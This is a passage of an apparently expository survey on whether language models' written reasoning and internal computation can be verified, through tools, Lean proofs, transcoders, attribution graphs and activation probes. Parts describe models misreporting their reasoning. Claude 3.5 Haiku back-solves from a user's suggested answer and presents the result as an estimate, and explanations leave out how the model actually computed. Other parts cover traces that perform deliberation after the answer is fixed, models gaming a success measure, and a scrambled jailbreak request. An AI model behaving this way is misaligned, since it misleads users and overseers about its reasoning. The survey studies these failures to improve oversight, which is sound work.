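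### When the model calls a tool but writes the answer

Many current systems call tools partway through a trace and then write the answer themselves. This removes the guarantee, because the model can ignore what the tool returned. *CodeV* (2025) tested two models that answer questions about images and can crop them for a closer look. Among correct answers, a judge found the crops relevant to the question in 57% of tool calls for DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel-Reasoner. The paper suggests the models often guessed from cues such as the answer options. A medical model could likewise zoom in on one part of a scan and base its diagnosis on something else.

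A log can record exactly which tool a model called, with what input and what result. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) argues that a useful record must also show why the model chose the tool, where the input came from and how the result affected later decisions. The log can't establish those reasons or effects, so investigators would need the same kinds of experiments they use on ordinary traces.

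The guarantee returns if the tool performs the last step. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests whether models follow an intermediate structure, such as a program's execution trace, when an experimenter edits it. On a set of coding questions, Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed the edits much less often than smaller Llama and Falcon models. The paper concludes that capable code models seem to bypass the trace and work out the answer from the program itself. When the models had to pass the structure to a tool that computed the answer, the measured gap in faithfulness nearly disappeared, and the Qwen models improved most.

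The design partly explains this, since the model then only has to copy the structure into the tool's input. The test also begins after the structure exists, so it can't show how a model arrives at a particular structure. It does confirm, with newer models, that an external aid can restore the answer's causal dependence on the trace when a capable model would otherwise answer without using it.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that the accuracy gain comes from running the code. After a model had solved one step of a task with a program, the researchers left the program and its output in view but told the model it could no longer run anything. The model got little benefit from the earlier program, or from up to three chances to revise its prediction for the next step. This agrees with what Lyu and colleagues found when they removed the interpreter.

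### Supervising the process

In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant, argued for designing and training whole systems in this modular way. They call a system process-based if people understand how the task divides into steps and supervise the steps directly. In an outcome-based system, training adjusts all the parts together to improve the final result.

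One of their examples is finding out whether iron supplements would help a particular person. A process-based system would clarify the question, search for studies, check each one for relevance, randomisation and risk of bias, discard those that fail, and summarise the rest. People could give examples and feedback for each step without knowing whether the supplements eventually worked.

Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to prefer this. For tasks such as forecasts over decades, nobody can collect enough outcomes to train on. Also, a capable system trained on a measure of success may learn to make the measure look good without doing what people wanted. They argue that limiting the computation inside each part, and the unreadable information passed between parts, leaves less room for a system to hide extensive knowledge. They see the proposal as a complement to research on the network's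 internals.

Dividing a system into parts isn't enough to make it interpretable. Stuhlmüller and Byun mention MuZero, which learned to play chess and Go using three networks, including one meant to predict how the game's state changes. Training adjusted all three together to improve results, so the prediction network need not contain anything a person would recognise as a model of the game. Creswell and Shanahan avoided this problem by training each model separately and never training the whole system for final accuracy.

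Developers have a strong incentive to train a whole system end to end. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that doing so can almost always improve the system's score on any one measure, and that it soon changes what the parts mean. They suggest that an advanced process-based system could reject changes that blur its parts' roles. A commenter on Ought's post doubted that the people running such a system would keep that rule when better results were available. Another objection in the comments was that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the desired outcome.

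Developers have since trained reasoning models largely on outcomes, as DeepSeek-AI did. Some researchers reward individual steps instead, and Young cites Lightman and colleagues' finding that checking steps works better than checking outcomes in mathematics. But one network still writes the whole trace with access to the full question, so a correct step may not have influenced the answer.

### Whether the question survives translation

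Code and solvers work only for questions that someone can express formally. Young objects on these grounds that Lyu and colleagues' method doesn't generalise to open-ended reasoning. A program can add up a score from a list of symptoms, but no accepted formal rule determines whether a shadow on a scan looks suspicious. The model would have to enter that judgement as an input, and the program would show how the input was used but not how the model made the judgement, which is what a doctor most wants to understand.

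Translating a question into logic can change its meaning, even when the question seems suited to logic. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut found that models can give valid proofs based on a wrong translation of the problem. A language model used as a judge caught obvious fabrications but missed subtler changes. The study's key analyses use few cases, including 29 errors that involved a wrong translation, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

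In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tried to detect such errors when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translated Texas transport and wildlife laws into logic. Here "faithful" means preserving the original's meaning. Their method translates a rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again, then uses a formal tool to check whether the two logical versions are equivalent. Rules that failed the check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as those that passed.

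Agreement between the two logical versions is weaker evidence, because both can contain the same error. If the first translation drops an exception for emergency vehicles and the English version accurately describes the faulty rule, the second logical version will also lack the exception.

### Proofs that a machine has checked

Mathematics is the most favourable case for moving reasoning out of the network, because a formal language can express both the claim and the whole argument for it. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from its axioms, definitions and earlier results. *FaithformBench* (2026) uses a simple inference about real numbers as an example: if $a > b$ and $b > c$, then $a > c$. In Lean, one can write it as:

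```lean
example (a b c : ℝ) (h₁ : a > b) (h₂ : b > c) : a > c :=
  lt_trans h₂ h₁
```

The first line names the two assumptions and states the conclusion. The second applies a library theorem, the transitivity of "less than", to the assumptions. If Lean accepts the proof, the statement is true however unreliable the model is, assuming that Lean's own checker is sound.

But the proof doesn't show how the model found it. The model might have remembered this line from its training data, tried a hundred others that Lean rejected, or worked out which theorem it needed. The accepted text would be the same in all three cases. Even with a longer proof, someone can read every line without learning why the model chose one lemma over another.

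A Lean proof therefore provides a justification. Someone who knows the language can follow it, and it contains everything needed to get from the assumptions to the conclusion, which Emmons and colleagues would call full coverage. In Lipton's terms, the proof is decomposable because each line has a definite meaning, but the network that wrote it isn't. The proof is sound but needn't be faithful to how the model found it, whereas a trace that accurately reports the model's own miscalculation is faithful but unsound.

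This is enough for a mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true and why. A doctor who can check a diagnosis against medical knowledge gets the same thing, but with much less certainty. Someone who wants to predict which theorems the model will fail to prove, or to know whether it copied the proof, has to study the model in other ways.

The formal statement can also differ from the claim someone wanted to prove. For example, inferring $a > c$ from $a > b$ and $c > b$ is invalid, since it fails for $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $c = 3$. If a model translates $c > b$ as $b > c$, Lean will accept the proof above, and the mistake in the original argument will disappear. *FaithformBench* calls this silent correction. It matters especially when someone uses Lean to check the steps of a reasoning trace, because a wrong step then passes.

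Lean can't detect the change because it isn't given the original sentence. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) adds that such sentences rely on unstated mathematical conventions, whereas a formal expression has a precisely specified meaning. The paper proposes generating related statements from the original sentence and testing whether the formal version has the expected logical relations to them.

Language models are not yet dependable judges of these translations. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) withheld the surrounding context and assumptions from 146 test items. Of the items that became undecidable as a result, GPT-6 Astra identified only 28.2% as undecidable. So anyone who relies on a machine-checked proof still has to read the formal statement and its definitions, though these are often much shorter than the proof.

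## Replacing parts of the network with readable parts

The search that produces a Lean proof takes place inside the network, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe such computation directly. Many of them test a description by replacing one part of the network with something readable and measuring how much the model's behaviour changes. The test doesn't rely on what the model writes about itself, and a description can't pass it just by sounding convincing.

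### Drop-in replacements

An early form of this standard appeared in a forum discussion of *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). The post described the hope of Olah, an interpretability researcher, that people could turn a neural network into code they understood, even if the code were as long as the Linux kernel. A commenter asked what it would mean for such code to be faithful to the network. Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah at OpenAI, replied that faithfulness is a matter of degree, since tiny rounding differences make exactly identical outputs nearly impossible. Under his working definition, an interpretable network was faithful if it could serve as a "drop-in replacement" for the original without affecting its final accuracy. Researchers could round the weights or delete those that made no difference to accuracy, but Goh said his team did not want interpretable approximations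 of the network.

Equal accuracy is weak evidence that a substitute explains the part it replaces. For example, a pocket calculator could replace whatever part of a model adds numbers, and might even raise the model's accuracy, without showing how the network had added them. Two systems can also be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Researchers therefore also compare the probabilities that the original and the substitute give to each possible next token, and change something inside both to see whether they respond in the same way. This second check is similar to the test used in causal abstraction to evaluate a trace.

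Most of the substitutes researchers have built for parts of trained language models fail to meet Goh's definition because they noticeably change the outputs. How much these approximations explain depends on what they leave out.

### Python programs for attention patterns

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, wrote programs to compute the weights that attention heads give to tokens. For a text of $n$ tokens, the weights form a table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, in which each row sums to 1. The method has four steps:

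1. Run the model on simple children's stories and record each head's tables.
2. Give a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, a summary of a head's weights and ask it for a Python function that produces the table from the text alone.
3. Score the function, show the language model where it did best and worst, and let it revise the function once.
4. For each head, select the best-scoring program from all those written for the same model's heads.

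The score is the overlap between the true table $A$ and the program's table $\hat{A}$:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Suppose a text has two tokens and the true rows are [1, 0] and [0.7, 0.3]. A program that puts all the weight on the first token gives [1, 0] for both rows. The smaller values in each position add up to 1 + 0 + 0.7 + 0 = 1.7 and the larger ones to 1 + 0 + 1 + 0.3 = 2.3, so the overlap is 1.7/2.3, or about 0.74. The first row matches automatically because the first token can attend only to itself.

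The researchers made 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, for about $150. The main text gives an average overlap of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, but an appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. The fit was worse for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. The best program for a head was one written for a different head in 95.8% of cases for GPT-2 and 99.9% for TinyLlama. Many of the best-fitting programs put most of the weight on the first token.

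Hayes and colleagues tested whether the programs could replace the heads by inserting them into the running models, starting with the best fits. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Replacing a quarter of the heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average, for example from 10 to 11.6. This test used the same collection of stories from which the language model had derived the programs. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, they could replace 30% to 40% of the heads without a significant loss of accuracy. However, each benchmark had only 200 questions, so a drop of a few points could have gone undetected.

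Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method almost completely captures what up to 30–40% of the heads do, but one of their controls casts doubt on this. Instead of replacing heads with programs, they set the heads' contributions to zero in the same order, starting with the best fits. On the benchmarks, this did about as little harm as the programs until roughly half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were removed. TinyLlama's perplexity also rose about equally in both conditions until about a quarter of its heads were replaced or removed. The paper suggests that the easiest heads to fit are mostly attention sinks, which put their weight on the first token and contribute little. A program that replaces such a head can pass the test even if it doesn't explain what the head does.

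Replacing heads with programs gave lower perplexity than deleting them at every level of replacement in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, and in the third model once the replacements reached more important heads. A second control replaced heads with programs of the wrong type, and perplexity rose more than tenfold within the first 5% to 10% of heads. So the programs capture something about the heads, but deletion is a better baseline than the intact model for measuring how much.

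Even a perfect program would explain only which tokens a head attends to. The network's matrices still determine what information the head takes from those tokens and how later layers use it. The programs may also call spaCy, a library that analyses grammar with trained models, so part of the explanation can depend on another network.

### Transcoders

The MLP, the other part of each layer, is harder to describe. Its basic units are neurons, the numbers it computes between its two matrix multiplications. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each one over many neurons.

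A transcoder is a wider layer that researchers train to approximate an MLP's output for each token, given the same input vector. Its units, called features, are more readable than the MLP's, and only a few may be active at a time. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "the word *digital*" or "a number ending in 6".

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the vector that enters at layer $\ell$, the activations of that layer's features are

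$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell)$$

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output at layer $\ell$ then adds up what the features of that layer and all earlier ones contribute:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training adjusts the matrices to reduce the sum of two quantities. The first is the squared difference between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and the MLP's true output $y^\ell$, added up over the layers. The second is a penalty that grows with the number and strength of the active features. Without this penalty, the transcoder could use thousands of features for every token, too many for a person to interpret.

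Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token.

### Putting the labels to the test

A transcoder is readable only if its features' labels are right. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features for one MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open-weight model, and had a language model label each feature with a one-sentence description. A second model, with 8 billion parameters, then read each label and a passage of text, and predicted how active the feature should be on the last token. The researchers replaced the real activations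 with these predictions and measured how well Pythia predicted the next token.

The researchers measured the damage by comparing the altered model with earlier versions of Pythia saved during its training. Swapping the MLP for the transcoder alone made Pythia about as good as a version trained on 25% of the data. When they also predicted all the features from their descriptions, its performance fell to that of a version trained on 10% to 15%. Setting the MLP's output to zero did about as much damage.

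The main problem was false positives, or inactive features predicted to be active. Only 32 features are active at a time, but even if the predictions were right for 99% of the inactive features, over 300 would be wrongly predicted to be active. The actual figure was around 80%, which would mean about 6,500 false positives. The researchers corrected for this by rescaling each feature's predictions to match how often and how strongly it is normally active, but that also removed many correct predictions.

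The model making the predictions may be responsible for some of the failure. Results improved when the researchers used a more accurate rescaling. But one-sentence descriptions are probably too vague in any case. A label such as "names of cities" might fit every text on which a feature is active and also many on which it is not. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a good description has to identify the contexts in which a feature is inactive, which a person judging whether the label is plausible might never check.

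Ameisen and colleagues mostly relied on labels written by people, which they found more reliable than automatic ones. They still made many mistakes when they labelled arithmetic features from example texts alone. For instance, they thought one feature responded to sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They found the error because they could run the model on every addition of two numbers below 100. The same check isn't possible for a feature related to, say, harmful requests, because nobody can list every possible input.

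### From a replacement model to an attribution graph

A replacement model substitutes transcoder outputs for every MLP output in a model and leaves the attention heads unchanged. For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher, because they left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. But the replacement model is still far from a drop-in substitute for the original, because each transcoder makes small errors that compound in later layers.

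To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt and record its attention weights, the scaling factors in its normalisation steps, and the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's estimate. They then fix the attention weights and scaling factors at their recorded values and add the differences back in as constants, called error terms:

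$$\hat{y}^\ell + (y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell) = y^\ell$$

The local replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the transcoder is right. The outputs would match even if the transcoder were filled with random numbers, but the error terms would be larger.

The local replacement model and the original model can behave differently after an experimenter changes something. Suppose that one number in an MLP's output is 10, the transcoder estimates 8, and the error term is 2. If the experimenter suppresses a feature in an earlier layer and the transcoder's estimate falls to 5, the local replacement model gives 5 + 2 = 7, because the error term stays fixed. The original model might also give 7, or it might give 9.

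From the local replacement model, the researchers draw an attribution graph, which shows how information flowed from the prompt to one output token. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. With the attention weights and scaling factors fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, and the weight of all the direct paths from $s$ to feature $t$ is $w_{s \to t}$, the edge between them is

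$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The edges leading into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. For example, an edge from a feature with an activation of 2, through a weight of 0.5, adds 1 to that sum. A feature can also affect another indirectly, through features in between, and this appears in the graph as a path with several edges.

A full graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. The researchers remove the nodes with the least influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so they group similar features by hand into larger units. They simplify the graph again for the published diagrams, leaving out parts they consider necessary but uninteresting. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic,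 Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode have since worked together to replicate and extend these methods.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced its answer, 95. Its graph has several parallel paths:

- In the path for the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates features for a sum ending in 5.
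- In the low-precision path, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers activate features for the approximate size of the sum.
- A path of medium precision narrows the sum down to a value near 92.

These paths combine near the end of the network. A number that is close to 92 and ends in 5 is probably 95. Almost no features represent the full answer before the last layers.

The features for pairs of endings are necessary because of how a single feature works. It adds up the contributions of its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Let $f(a, b)$ be the amount by which the total exceeds the threshold when the numbers are $a$ and $b$. Since each number contributes separately,

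$$f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)$$

A feature that detected every sum of 5 would make both terms on the left positive. At least one term on the right would then have to be positive too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The transcoder therefore can't detect a sum in one step. It first needs features for particular combinations of numbers.

The researchers tested the graph by setting groups of features in the original model to the negative of their normal activation, which had largely the effects they expected. When they did this to the feature for a 6 at the end of the first number, the path for the last digit collapsed, but the path for the size of the sum remained mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had kept the approximate size and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. When they suppressed the 9 instead, the model answered 91, though by the same reasoning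 it should have answered 92. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

Anthropic researchers also asked the model how it had added the numbers. It described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Barez and colleagues cite this example as evidence of an incomplete explanation. The model gave the description after answering, so it was not a reasoning trace that the model could have used to find the answer. The school method is a sound justification for 95, and the graph contains something like its first step, but the description leaves out the estimate of the sum's size. This is probably because the model learned how people explain addition from text and learned to add by a separate process, without needing to connect the two.

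### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In the second Anthropic case, the model wrote its steps before the answer. The user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 5 times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down to a whole number, and said they had got 4 by hand. The model had no calculator and no realistic way to compute this cosine. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4, so it answered 4. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

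The researchers drew an attribution graph for the 0.8, which traced it to the 4 in the user's message and to the upcoming multiplication by 5. The model seems to have calculated the value that would give the suggested answer, then presented it as an estimate of the cosine.

This trace would pass many tests of the first three premises. It is readable, 4 follows from 0.8 by ordinary arithmetic, and the answer may well depend on the written 0.8. But the trace leaves out where the 0.8 came from, so premise 4 fails. It also illustrates Zaman and Srivastava's finding, from their mediation analysis, that a hint can affect an answer through the trace. A hint test could have shown that the user's suggestion changed the answer. If the graph describes the original model correctly, it also shows at which step the suggestion entered the calculation.

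The researchers chose which two cases to publish, so the cases don't show how often models work in these ways. Each graph also explains only one token, and the trace of a current reasoning model can have thousands. Even with a correct graph for every token, someone would still have to combine them.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Since the method fixes the attention weights, a graph can show which earlier token information came from, but not why the model attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended and gave it three years to choose from, labelled A, B and C. The graph for its answer, B, showed little more than a feature for text after "(B)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In other experiments, the researchers found features that appear to mark the correct option, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

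The same limitation applies to a diagnosis. If the model took its answer from a note in the patient's file, the doctor might see the note's influence in a graph. But the graph wouldn't show why the model attended to the note rather than to a finding in the scan.

Error terms are another gap, because they influence other nodes but nothing in the graph explains where they come from. In most of the published examples, enough of the computation passes through features for the graph to be useful. But when the researchers gave Haiku a malware request written with scrambled letters and odd capitals, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms. Haiku refused, and the researchers could not trace why. Transcoders learn from typical text and are likely to do worst on unusual text, which is a disadvantage when investigating attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

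Graphs also normally show only active features, although an inactive feature can matter. In Haiku, features for a known person or a question with a known answer suppress other features that lead the model to say it can't answer. Explaining why the model made up an answer requires explaining why these "can't answer" features were inactive. The researchers could find such features by comparing similar prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented Michael Batkin, but they first had to suspect what was missing.

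### Four ways to measure a substitute

The simplest measure is reconstruction error, the difference between the substitute's output and that of the part it replaces. Researchers often report it as the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average output. A perfect substitute scores 0, and one that always gives the average output scores 1. Ameisen and colleagues report normalised errors of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. This measure counts differences of the same size equally, even though some affect the model's answer and others don't.

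KL divergence compares the final predictions instead. If the original gives each possible next token the probability $P(t)$ and the altered model gives it $Q(t)$, the divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

KL divergence is 0 if the original and altered models give identical probabilities. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the altered model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.04 with natural logarithms. KL divergence measures changes that affect the output, but a substitute can produce the same output by different means.

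An attribution graph's replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt through features, without passing through an error term. Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from one feature and 40% from an error term, and that feature gets 60% of its input from the prompt and 40% from an error term. The replacement score is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Part of this advantage comes from shorter paths, because one cross-layer feature can replace a chain of similar features in successive layers. If the original model uses that chain, the graph is easier to read but less accurate.

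Intervention tests come closest to showing whether the substitute works like the original. The researchers suppress or strengthen a feature in the original model and check whether the graph predicted the effect. Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean that both put all the cases in the same order.

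This result is encouraging, but the tests are less strict than they may seem. The first link in a chain is almost guaranteed to behave as predicted, because the researchers calculate it from the same fixed weights they use in the intervention, so only the effects further along really test the prediction. In the case studies, the researchers also changed whole groups of features at once and reported the layer where the intervention had the most effect. To change the answer, they often had to push features well below zero instead of turning them off, which suggests that the features capture only part of the mechanism.

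A broader test was less favourable. The researchers made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, and compared their responses. One layer later, the directions of the changes were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The differences then grew from layer to layer. The local replacement model reproduces the original's output perfectly, but it only roughly matches the original's responses to interventions, which an explanation needs to get right.

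### Transcoder features that are single neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, although the case for transcoders assumes that neurons are poor units of explanation. They examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and compared each feature's input and output weight vectors with those of every neuron in the MLP. They counted a feature as a neuron feature if both its vectors had a cosine similarity above roughly 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

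These are a minority of each transcoder's features, but they are active far more often than the rest. In late layers, they account for around half of all activations and at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one transcoder. They are much less common in early layers.

The remaining features seem to depend more on chance. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other, and nearly half of those were neuron features. In smaller transcoders, neuron features made up well over half of the matches. If a feature disappears when researchers repeat the training, its label may describe the transcoder more than the network.

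Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input. In the layer they studied most closely, the full transcoder's response had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the MLP's. The neuron features alone scored the same, while the features that aren't copies of neurons scored 0.05 alone. These other features therefore improve the reconstruction but add almost nothing to this measure of whether the transcoder works like the MLP.

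The two papers report different results for neurons as substitutes. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders beat neurons on every measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons for each token and also got poor results at first, so they trained a single matrix to adjust the neurons' output. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, although their reconstruction error was still much higher. The comparison gives the neurons an advantage, because they trained the matrix partly to reduce KL divergence, while transcoders are usually trained to reduce reconstruction error. It still shows that one substitute can copy an MLP's output less accurately than another but better preserve the model's predictions. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a transcoder has captured what matters for those predictions.

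Transcoders still have advantages over neurons. They had features for particular two-word phrases, which single neurons almost never detected. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each responded to several things, while the transcoder had features that responded only to red. Attribution graphs built from some of the transcoders also had higher replacement scores than those built from neurons, at the number of active features researchers normally use.

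Earlier work had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B mostly to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that matched these neurons, and removing their contributions reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. This suggests that the features in an arithmetic graph can correspond to something real in the network. The result doesn't directly confirm the graph for 36 + 59, because that graph describes a different model and uses a cross-layer transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only two cross-layer transcoders, and their preliminary results suggest that the connections across layers may not match how the original model works.

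### Networks built to be readable

Researchers can also train a network that is readable from the start, rather than approximating a finished one. In 2023, Friedman, Wettig and Chen introduced Transformer Programs, a modified kind of transformer whose parts can only perform simple, discrete operations. After training, a procedure converts the network into a Python program that computes the same thing, so the explanation needs no error terms. However, Hayes and colleagues point out that such methods restrict the architecture or require training from scratch, so they can't explain an existing model. Transformer Programs handled small tasks, such as sorting short lists and recognising balanced brackets, but nobody has turned a capable chatbot into one.

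Leo Gao and other researchers at OpenAI used a looser restriction. They trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they could isolate a small group of connected parts that performed the task. To test a group, they fixed everything outside it at its average value and checked whether the model could still do the task. The groups were much smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well, and in the simplest cases a person could follow every step.

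For a given size, a model with fewer non-zero weights is easier to understand but predicts text less well. Making the model larger improves both interpretability and prediction, but these sparse networks need far more computation than ordinary ones of the same ability. The models that Gao and his colleagues could explain were tiny by current standards, and they performed tasks that a large model does without written reasoning.

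## Checking the written reasoning against the network's internal state

A written reasoning trace can cover thousands of tokens but may misdescribe the computation that produced them, while an attribution graph describes the computation more directly but for only one token. Several studies have compared a model's written steps with its activations to see whether one can confirm or correct the other.

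### Settling on an answer before the trace does

The simplest tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes to find out when a reasoning model settles on its answer. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B four-option questions from MMLU and from GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA. They then compared three ways of predicting the model's final answer from the first part of its trace:

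- A probe takes one layer's activations for all the tokens so far, gives each token a learned weight, and outputs a probability for each option.
- In forced answering, the researchers stop the trace and make the model answer immediately, as Lanham and colleagues did.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the trace so far and either names an option or replies that the model hasn't indicated one yet.

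The researchers trained the probes to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong, from MMLU traces cut off at random points. For R1, the best probe averaged 88% accuracy over all positions in new traces. A probe that used one token at a time reached 32%, barely above chance, so the information is not available at every token.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarise the difference with a performativity rate, which is the slope of the monitor's accuracy over the trace minus the slope of the probe's. If the monitor's accuracy rises from 35% to 95% while the probe's rises from 85% to 95%, the rate is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A rate near 0 means that both improve at about the same pace.

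| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the harder questions, the gap nearly disappears for R1 but only halves for GPT-OSS. The probes might have done worse on GPQA-Diamond because the researchers trained them only on MMLU, but forced answering needs no training and shows the same pattern.

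One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave R1's eventual answer a probability above 90% before the trace began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. Another question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the trace and the probe's prediction changed.

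A reader might have guessed the answer to the first question early too. The monitor was told not to solve the question itself and to treat a review of the options as neutral, so the gap shows only that the model hadn't yet committed to an answer in the text. The probe might also have solved the questions itself instead of detecting the model's answer. Boppana and colleagues checked for this by training a probe on random labels, and it predicted no better than chance. But any probe trained on random labels would fail on new questions, so the check doesn't rule this out. Forced answering is better evidence because the model itself gives the answer.

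The rest of the trace can still be accurate when the answer is predictable early. R1 may have recalled the meaning of "New World Order" and then correctly explained why the other options were wrong. The probe shows when the answer became predictable, but not what produced it.

### Whether "wait" means anything

Boppana and colleagues also looked at steps in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or reported a new insight. In the 215 of 522 MMLU traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, these made up about 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in the other traces. If R1 produced them only for show, they should be equally common in both groups.

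The abstract says that these remarks occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, which overstates a difference of about two to one. The timing of the remarks was also inconsistent. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider soon after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, but this pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed with the length of the window. So a "wait" in a trace is some evidence that the answer is still open, but a reader can't rely on any particular one. Likewise, only one of the two similar remarks in Du and colleagues' geometry trace mattered.

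A probe's confidence can also be used to decide when to stop the reasoning. Ending R1's MMLU traces once the probe was 95% confident kept 97% of the original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of the accuracy and used half as many tokens. So even on hard questions, a good part of the trace comes after the probe can predict the answer.

### Detecting a wrong step from an attribution graph

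Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, asked whether a step's attribution graph, which shows how features influenced one another and the output, could reveal that the step was wrong. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model that writes fairly short traces. Their method has four stages:

1. Replace the MLP in every layer with a transcoder.
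2. Draw an attribution graph for the last token of each written step, and keep the parts that account for most of the influence on the output.
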